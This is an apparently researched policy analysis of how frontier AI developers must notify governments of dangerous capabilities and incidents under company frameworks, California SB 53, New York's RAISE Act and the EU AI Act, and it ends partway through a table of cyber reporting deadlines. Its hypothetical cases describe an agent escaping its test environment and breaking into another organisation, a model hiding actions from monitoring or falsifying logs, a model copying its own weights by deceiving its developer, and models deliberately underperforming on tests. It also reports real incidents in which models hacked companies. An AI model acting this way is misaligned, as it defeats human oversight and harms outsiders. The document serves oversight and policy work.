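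The legislature made it a violation for a developer not to comply with its own framework. If a company's framework said it "will notify" a government about dangerous models and it didn't, the attorney general could seek a fine. Google's promise to "aim to share" information would be much harder to enforce, since the company would only have to show that it had tried. A developer that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to choose the weaker wording.

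It is less clear which documents this rule covers. OpenAI could argue that its Frontier Governance Framework is binding but its Preparedness Framework isn't, because it wrote only the first to meet legal requirements. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework also fits that definition. If a court accepted this argument, a company could prevent the state from enforcing its voluntary promises by putting them in a separate document.

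A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. It could therefore drop a notification clause, though it would have to explain why if the change was material.

### Penalties and enforcement in California

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to send or publish a required document, violates its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

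SB 53 requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report, but it has no fine for smaller ones that fail to. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, which is above $500 million, though fines for several violations could add up.

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can investigate without relying on it. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026, during an inquiry into incidents involving its models. The state is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate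 safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines frontier developer, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law does. It also requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

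New York requires the same four items in an incident report and has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. The two states differ mainly on the following points.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
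| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
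| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Copies to the state if a developer follows a federal standard instead | Not required | Required |

New York's 72-hour deadline leaves a company much less room to delay by investigating. For example, engineers might read a log on Monday showing that a model in ordinary use had hidden its actions from the company's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and executives might agree on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours would start on Monday if the log was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the report would be due on Thursday, a day before the executives agreed. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday and had 15 days from then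 to report it.

The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) does not specify which of the two starting points applies. The earlier one probably does, because otherwise a company could make the "reasonable belief" test meaningless by delaying its decision.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents in New York as well, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) notes. As in California, the main fines apply only to large developers, and the attorney general must seek them in court. The act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue.

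Reports in New York go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT has express authority to share internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, with other government bodies. In September, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggested sharing confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would give states without their own AI laws some access to what New York learns.

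### New York's registration and rulemaking

DIGIT opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

The statement must list the developer's name, its offices in New York, its significant owners and three people whom officials can contact, but it does not cover what the developer's models can do. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and pay a share of the cost of running the registration system. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information.

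The RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider rules that add reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The legislature gave examples, such as information after an incident and plans for sharing information, but did not limit DIGIT to them. DIGIT could try to use this power to require notice whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer might argue in court that legislators did not intend such a duty, since they tied the act's urgent reports to incidents. In California, Cal OES's stated rulemaking power under SB 53 covers only the choice of federal standards, so a similar requirement would probably need a new statute.

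Spangler (2026) reported in September that Hochul said the state could go beyond the act and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. A spokesperson would not detail the enforcement actions New York could take against companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In Illinois, SB 315 will impose similar duties from the start of 2027 and require independent audits of safety compliance.

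### Following a federal standard instead

Both states let a developer follow a federal standard instead of their own incident-reporting rules. Cal OES or DIGIT would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer would then have to declare that it intended to follow that standard. Meeting the standard would count as complying with the state's rules, and failing to meet it would violate state law.

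Because a state can designate federal guidance, it could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable against companies that chose to follow it. For example, CAISI might publish guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours. If California designated that guidance, it could fine a large developer that had opted in and then missed the deadline, although no federal official could have punished the developer.

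New York would receive copies of the federal reports at the same time as the federal authorities, but SB 53 has no such requirement for California. A developer that chose to report under a federal standard would still have to send both states its internal-use summaries, because those come under separate provisions. This option has little practical value while federal oversight remains mostly voluntary and few federal reporting standards exist.

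### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. A president normally can't preempt state laws by executive order without authority from Congress, so President Trump's December 2025 order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions.

Two congressional drafts in 2026 would have gone further. One, proposed in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

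In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

If Congress blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating federal equivalents, developers would no longer have to send incident reports or internal-use summaries under them, and their frameworks would become voluntary promises again. But a federal law that required developers to report dangerous capabilities before release could give officials more warning than either state's law does now.

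In late October, Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while states pressed ahead. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws would probably survive, but that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

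## Reporting duties in the European Union

The AI Act applies to developers that offer models in any European Union member state, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. A developer must notify the Commission when a model is powerful enough to come under the Act's strictest rules, and all developers of such models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice also send the office their safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models.

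### Notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

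Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer learns that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The law firm Freshfields noted that the notice may be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold. Neither California nor New York requires notice of a particular model this early.

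The developer must show in the notice that the model meets the test, mainly by estimating the computing power used, but does not have to describe what the model can do. In the biological example, the developer would send the same notice whether the model helped novices a great deal or not at all. The AI Office would know that a powerful model was coming and could ask about it.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as systemic-risk, including after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

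The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon be too low to single out the most dangerous models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the test.

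### Frameworks and Model Reports under the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or any update to it.

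The framework must normally define tiers of risk based on what models can do, much like the capability thresholds in companies' own policies. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. For example, if a company's models already gave novices significant help with known biological weapons, and its next tier was helping experts create new ones, it would have to tell the AI Office roughly when it expected to reach that tier. The estimate is a form of advance notice, although it can be a wide range of dates and may prove wrong.

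The second document is the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the EU market. It must include:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- all test results that help explain the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
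- any available reports from independent evaluators;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in ability.

Only national security law can justify redacting the copy for the AI Office. Officials can use the samples to check whether the results support the company's conclusion. California's summaries of internal-use risk do not have to include any test results.

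The AI Office can let a company that it considers to be acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for accepting the risks and describes any developments that materially change the wider risk landscape. The public could therefore use a model for about three weeks before officials see the detailed test results.

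After release, a signatory must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because the model gained a new ability through further training or because there was a serious incident or near miss. The company has a "reasonable" time to prepare the update, then five business days to send it. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

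Under the Code, a signatory may not release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, and it does not owe the AI Office a Model Report on a model it never releases. If the developer in the biological example held its model back for this reason, the discovery could still lead it to revise its framework, and the AI Office would receive the revision with an explanation of the change. The AI Office could also read about the model in the forward-looking part of a report on an older one, but neither document would have to contain the test results.

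### Serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. The Act does not set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does.

| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the initial report |
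|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code allows late reports only in "exceptional circumstances".

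An initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also describe its response, give any recommendations it has for what the authorities should do, and note anything it doesn't yet know. California and New York require only the date, reasons and a short description.

While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the remaining risk. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, along with related patterns such as near misses. Companies must keep their records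 for at least five years.

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal criticised the form because it has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm wrote that it remained to be seen whether this would hold in practice.

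There is less official help with borderline cases. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covered only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excluded the Article 55 duty. One uncertain case is the theft of model weights that no one has yet used to cause harm. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft, but it also adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company could therefore argue that it had nothing to report yet.

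### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three of its chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

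xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the Model Reports and incident deadlines while rejecting the rest of the Code as "overreach", as TechInformed reported. Meta did not sign, saying the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". No major Chinese developer has signed.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and report those measures to the AI Office. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

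Meta and the Chinese developers must still notify the Commission of systemic-risk models and report serious incidents if they offer such models in the EU, but the Code's fixed deadlines don't apply to them. If one of Meta's models played a part in a serious cyberattack and Meta reported it after three weeks, the AI Office would have to show that this was an undue delay. The Code's five-day deadline would be an obvious benchmark, but Meta never agreed to it. The Commission also allows signatories to withdraw from the Code at any time.

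### How OpenAI and Google reflect these duties

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. In the summary, OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report after a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities. The summary does not restate the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents.

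OpenAI's wording on regular updates is looser than the Code's. The Code requires a new report on a company's most capable models every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed. One of the Code's exceptions covers a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed, while OpenAI's version covers a model whose capabilities have not "materially changed". If OpenAI gave a model new tools without making the model itself more capable, the Code could require a regular update that OpenAI's text would not.

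Google promised much more by signing the Code than it did in the notification clause of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it only aims to share information about unmitigated risks. Under the Code, it must send the AI Office the relevant test results for every new systemic-risk model it releases in the EU, even if it thinks its safeguards have dealt with the risks. The Framework's clause could still matter for unreleased models, which the Code's Model Reports don't cover.

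A company could also use its EU framework to promise more than EU rules require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes a commitment to tell government bodies about a model's ability to automate AI research before developing a model that reaches a set level of that ability. The commitment also covers models the company uses only internally.

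### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. It did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, and the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page keeps the two-week notice requirement.

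The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine developers for refusing an official request for information or answering it misleadingly. Its new powers include evaluating models, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

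Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it does not have to rely only on what companies report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the channel as open to people working with developers.

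The first major test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. On July 31, a Commission official said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). The official's quoted remarks don't give the dates of the notices, so they don't show whether the companies met the Code's five-day deadline. The companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In September, a Commission spokesman had warned that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

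Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin reported, because they read its exemption for research as covering tests of models too.

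## Which events start a duty to report

Each promise and law covers a different kind of event, so the same discovery can require a notice under one but not another. The three invented cases below show the differences, using a large developer that operates in California, New York and the EU, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and has adopted both Anthropic's 2025 notification clause and Google's current one. No real company has all of these duties, and New York's don't begin until January 2027. OpenAI's commitment to report incidents adds little here because it mostly follows what the law requires.

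### A possible biological threshold, with safeguards ready

Suppose tests suggest that an unreleased model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon, but the results are too mixed to show whether the model has crossed the company's threshold. Filters and tighter security are ready, and nobody has been harmed.

The 2025 clause would require a notice, because Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed when testers couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. The word "requires" in the clause refers to the protection the model needs, so it doesn't matter that the company already has that protection or hasn't released the model.

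Google's clause would probably not apply. Google must first assess that the model "has reached" a Critical Capability Level, and it may not do so on mixed results. Even if it does, it would normally conclude that the safeguards had left no "unmitigated" risk.

Neither California nor New York would require an incident report for the finding, because a test result doesn't count as an "incident" under the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), or under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The company would have to cover the finding in its regular summaries to the two states only if it formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whatever that assessment concluded.

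In the EU, a company must send the AI Office its test results in a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. It doesn't have to send a Model Report for a model it never releases.

### An agent that breaks into another organisation

In the second case, a developer tests the hacking skills of an agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters another organisation's computers, where it copies a few files and does little damage.

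Anthropic's 2025 clause had no trigger for an event like this break-in by an escaped agent. The break-in could lead the company to decide that the model needed ASL-3, and that decision would require a notice. But the 2025 policy listed hacking ability only as a subject for further study, so the company could instead strengthen its test environment and leave the model at ASL-2. The policy required internal procedures for emergencies such as a pause in training, a security incident involving weights, or a severe jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), but its examples did not include an escaped agent.

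The capability level in Google's framework closest to this event covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a Tracked Capability Level, but the notification clause covers only Critical ones. If the agent had also reached the Critical level for hacking, its escape would suggest that a safeguard had failed, but Google could still decide that such a small break-in did not show a "material risk to overall public safety".

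Under the two state laws, whether the company must report depends on whether the agent used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". If the agent went through an unlocked network connection in plain view of the company's monitoring, that would be a loss of control, but the laws cover loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. If the agent falsified its logs to hide what it was doing, the company might have to report, provided the deception also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

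The agent must have deceived the developer. Using a stolen password to enter the other organisation's network would not count, because it deceives that organisation instead. The laws also exclude behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A company might rely on that exclusion for a test of hacking skills, but the argument looks weak because such a test is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer.

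EU rules are less clear about which events count. The Code's five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach", and the Code lists cyberattacks as an example, but a few copied files may not be serious enough. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* found that the Code doesn't specify the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the duty to track and report these incidents lasts for the model's whole lifecycle. This suggests that events before release count, though lawyers who think the Act exempts research would disagree.

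If the break-in isn't a serious incident, it could still be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation that could have become one but didn't. A near miss involving the reported model or a similar one can oblige a company to update its Model Report. The AI Office might therefore learn of an escape by an unreleased agent through a revised report on a comparable model already on sale. The company would have to update that report only if the escape materially undermined its reasons for considering the released model's risks acceptable.

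### Stolen weights

In the last case, an intruder copies the weights of a model that has crossed a biological threshold, but nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

Theft of a model's weights would not require a new notice under Anthropic's 2025 clause, because the company would already have owed one when the model first required ASL-3. A theft would also not change the company's conclusion about how much protection the model needed, because Anthropic's testers had to assume from the start that someone might steal the weights, and to test versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities.

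Google's clause fits this case best. Google's framework notes that anyone who has the weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards, so the company could hardly call the risk mitigated. The clause would then apply unless Google considered the risk immaterial, for example because a similar model was already free to download. Google would still only have to "aim" to share information.

In California and New York, the company would not yet owe an incident report because of the words "results in death or bodily injury." According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments to California's bill added this condition to both the theft of weights and the loss of control.

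The condition also weakens the 24-hour rule. A developer must warn an authority within 24 hours if "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death", but a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. A company that knew a terrorist group had stolen its weights would have no duty under this rule to warn the police before the first injury. The duty could apply earlier if the model had copied its own weights by deceiving the company, because a dangerous deception can be reportable without any injury.

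The EU Code comes closest to a clear duty. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting the "exfiltration of model weights", which it defines broadly enough to include unauthorised access. Even where a company could argue that nobody was harmed, it is safer to read the Code as requiring a report, because the European Commission had signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

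### The results compared

The table gives the most likely answer in each case and the words that decide it.

| Rule | Biological finding, safeguards ready | Agent's break-in, little damage | Stolen weights, nobody hurt yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 clause | Yes: the model "requires" more than ASL-2 | No, unless the company decides that the model "requires" more than ASL-2 | No new notice; the company already owed one |
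| Google's 2026 clause | Probably not: the risk is not "unmitigated" | Probably not: no "material risk to overall public safety" | Probably, as an aim: the risk is now "unmitigated" |
| SB 53 | No: there is no "incident" | Only if the agent used "deceptive techniques" against its developer | No: the theft has not resulted in "death or bodily injury" |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | The same as SB 53 | No, for the same reason |
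| EU Code of Practice | Only on release: "placing on the market" | Unclear: the breach must be "serious" | Probably, within five days: "exfiltration" |

None of the five clearly requires a report of the agent's break-in, although it is the only case in which a model has already acted against an outsider. Under the state laws, the company might not have to file an incident report in any of the three cases, but a single added fact, such as a falsified log or an injury, would change that.

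The biological case shows the main difference between the two companies' clauses. One depends on whether the model's capabilities call for stronger protection, so the company must give notice even if its safeguards are good. The other depends on unmitigated risk, so it stops applying once the company judges its own safeguards adequate. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Officials who receive no notice cannot question that judgement, and may not know that the company made one.

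An advantage of Google's approach is that officials would receive fewer notices, each about a danger the company could not control. But a government may want to know about a dangerous ability even when one company has contained it, because other developers may soon have models with the same ability and weaker safeguards.

### When testers cannot rule out a threshold

Mixed results like those in the biological case may be common, and most of the rules handle them less clearly than Anthropic's did. At Google, a model with mixed results may cross an alert threshold, which starts an internal review of how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level. If reviewers find that it is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, they can reset the alert threshold. Governments are not guaranteed a role in this process.

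California and New York require summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so inconclusive assessments count as well as alarming ones. Under the EU Code, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its testers missed some of the model's capabilities. It must explain this margin in the Model Report, so the AI Office would learn about the doubts when the model is released.

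A finding that testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is weaker evidence than a finding that it has. Anthropic's clause would have required a notice in either case, without requiring the company to say which had occurred. An official who couldn't tell them apart might overreact to the weaker finding or, after several of those, ignore the stronger one.

### Models used only inside the company

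Anthropic's 2025 clause covered models that the company kept for its own use. The company's thresholds for automating AI research could require stronger security without stronger limits on users, and the need for stronger security alone would have triggered a notice.

Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, although it can run other checks earlier. For biological weapons and other misuse, its framework requires proof that deployment safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Google is therefore unlikely to find an unmitigated biological risk in a model that only its employees use. It is stricter about models that could speed up AI research, and reviews high-risk internal uses of them.

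State incident rules apply to internal use, and the report form includes a question about it. However, a company doesn't have to publish the risk summaries due at release when it gives a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation, because this isn't deployment under the laws. Outside testers could therefore confirm a dangerous biological ability without the state knowing.

### The second model to cross a threshold

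Frameworks may differ on whether a developer must notify a government again when its next model has the same dangerous biological ability as one it has already reported. Anthropic's 2025 clause would have required another notice, since it applied to "a model" and made no exception for repeats. Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has gained enough ability to undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, so a version with roughly the same abilities might never get the assessment on which the notification clause depends.

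Google also considers which dangerous models rivals have already released. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which covers publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", according to the text from AGORA. A company must therefore still count the risk from its own model even if a rival's chatbot already gives the same weapons advice.

Under the EU Code, a company can skip independent evaluation and six-monthly reports for a "similarly safe or safer model", but it must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison with an approved reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The company must also know the reference model in detail, so the reference model will usually be the company's own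 or one with public weights. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

A similar arrangement would suit capability notices. Developers would need to give a full account when a model first crosses a threshold or reaches a more dangerous level. When another model crosses the same threshold, a short notice could name it and describe any change in safeguards or access. Officials would learn how widely a capability had spread without rereading the same evidence.

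### Advance notice or incident reports

The main argument for advance notice is that some harms happen too fast, or are too hard to reverse, for a later report to help much. The EU Code lists both features among those that can make a risk systemic. The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Google's framework says defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build, whereas automated cyber-defence could help society adapt to hacking. Officials would therefore need more time to prepare for a biological threat.

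Incident reports concern events that have already happened, so investigators can examine logs, interview victims and check the company's account. The reports can also reveal problems that no one had thought to test for, such as a weakness in the test environment itself. Over time they can show patterns across companies. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's first annual report is due in 2028. But if the law covers only serious harm, there may be very few incidents to learn from until a disaster occurs, so reports of near misses would be valuable.

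Many of the objections to advance notice concern the thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticism that companies define their thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. It cites a British government recommendation that several observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Observers could usually agree on whether a model's weights had been stolen, because they could check whether someone had copied them, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a novice had received "significant" help.

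Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed replacing these thresholds with precursory capabilities, the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. Standards bodies would draw up a common list, and the Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among developers. The proposal is meant to improve companies' safety policies, but a notification clause could use the same list. For example, a company might notify a government when a model can reliably work out why a certain type of laboratory procedure failed, before testers know whether it can help someone make a whole weapon.

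Earlier triggers would cause more false alarms, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one trigger that it had set too low. Its first policy included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint that only prompted further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, would not call for ASL-3. If the original threshold had triggered a notice, Anthropic might have warned the government about an ability that it later considered less dangerous.

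Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 out of 200 models were dangerous, it would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so only about a third of the notices would be correct. If 100 were dangerous, it would flag 90 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, and 90 per cent of the notices would be correct. The objection should therefore weaken as dangerous abilities become more common.

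Weak tests can also miss a dangerous ability. Testers may lack the skill to draw it out, or the model may deliberately perform badly, and the EU Code tells companies to guard against both. Officials should therefore not treat the absence of a notice as evidence that a model is safe. Better testing takes time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Anthropic lengthened its testing cycle from three months to six because its teams had too little time to improve their methods.

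Under the EU's system for serious incidents, a company first reports what it knows, then sends updates and a final analysis. Developers could report capabilities the same way, sending a short preliminary notice when testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and a later notice that confirms or withdraws the first. This could limit both false alarms and delay, because officials would know from the start that the finding was provisional, and the company could not wait until it was certain to send the first notice.

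## Deadlines compared with cyber incident and data breach rules

A staged system of capability notices would need deadlines, which cyber security and data protection regulators have years of experience setting. The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. A company with 36 hours to report may be allowed to file later than one with 72 hours if its period starts later.

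### Four ways to start a deadline

A deadline can run from the moment an event occurs, which suits acts that the reporting company performs itself and therefore knows about. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, a company that pays a ransom to hackers will have 24 hours from the payment to report it. The EU's two-week notice for very large AI models works in much the same way, because a developer can measure the computing power used in its own training run. This starting point would be unfair for a break-in, because an intruder can stay hidden in a network for months and the deadline could pass before anyone knew there was something to report.

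California's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents runs from discovery, but it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000, partly for reporting a breach late. Staff at the American parent company had known about the problem for days before they told the Irish subsidiary, which had the duty to report.

Under CIRCIA and New York's RAISE Act, the reporting deadline starts running when a company has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. For example, if logs show that an account sent customer records to an outside address, a sensible person would conclude that a breach had probably happened, even before anyone knows who did it or how many customers it affects. A regulator can later read the same logs and argue that the company should have formed the belief sooner.

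**A finding that the event is serious.** The deadline set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, starts only when the executives decide that the breach is serious enough to matter to investors. They decide this on the following Tuesday. Regulators receive fewer trivial reports this way, but the company controls the starting date.

### The main rules

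| Rule | First report | Starts when the company | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred; makes the payment | CISA, the federal cyber security agency | Prompt updates until the incident is resolved |
| SEC | 4 business days | Determines that the incident is material | The public, through a filing with the SEC | Amendment within 4 business days of new required information |
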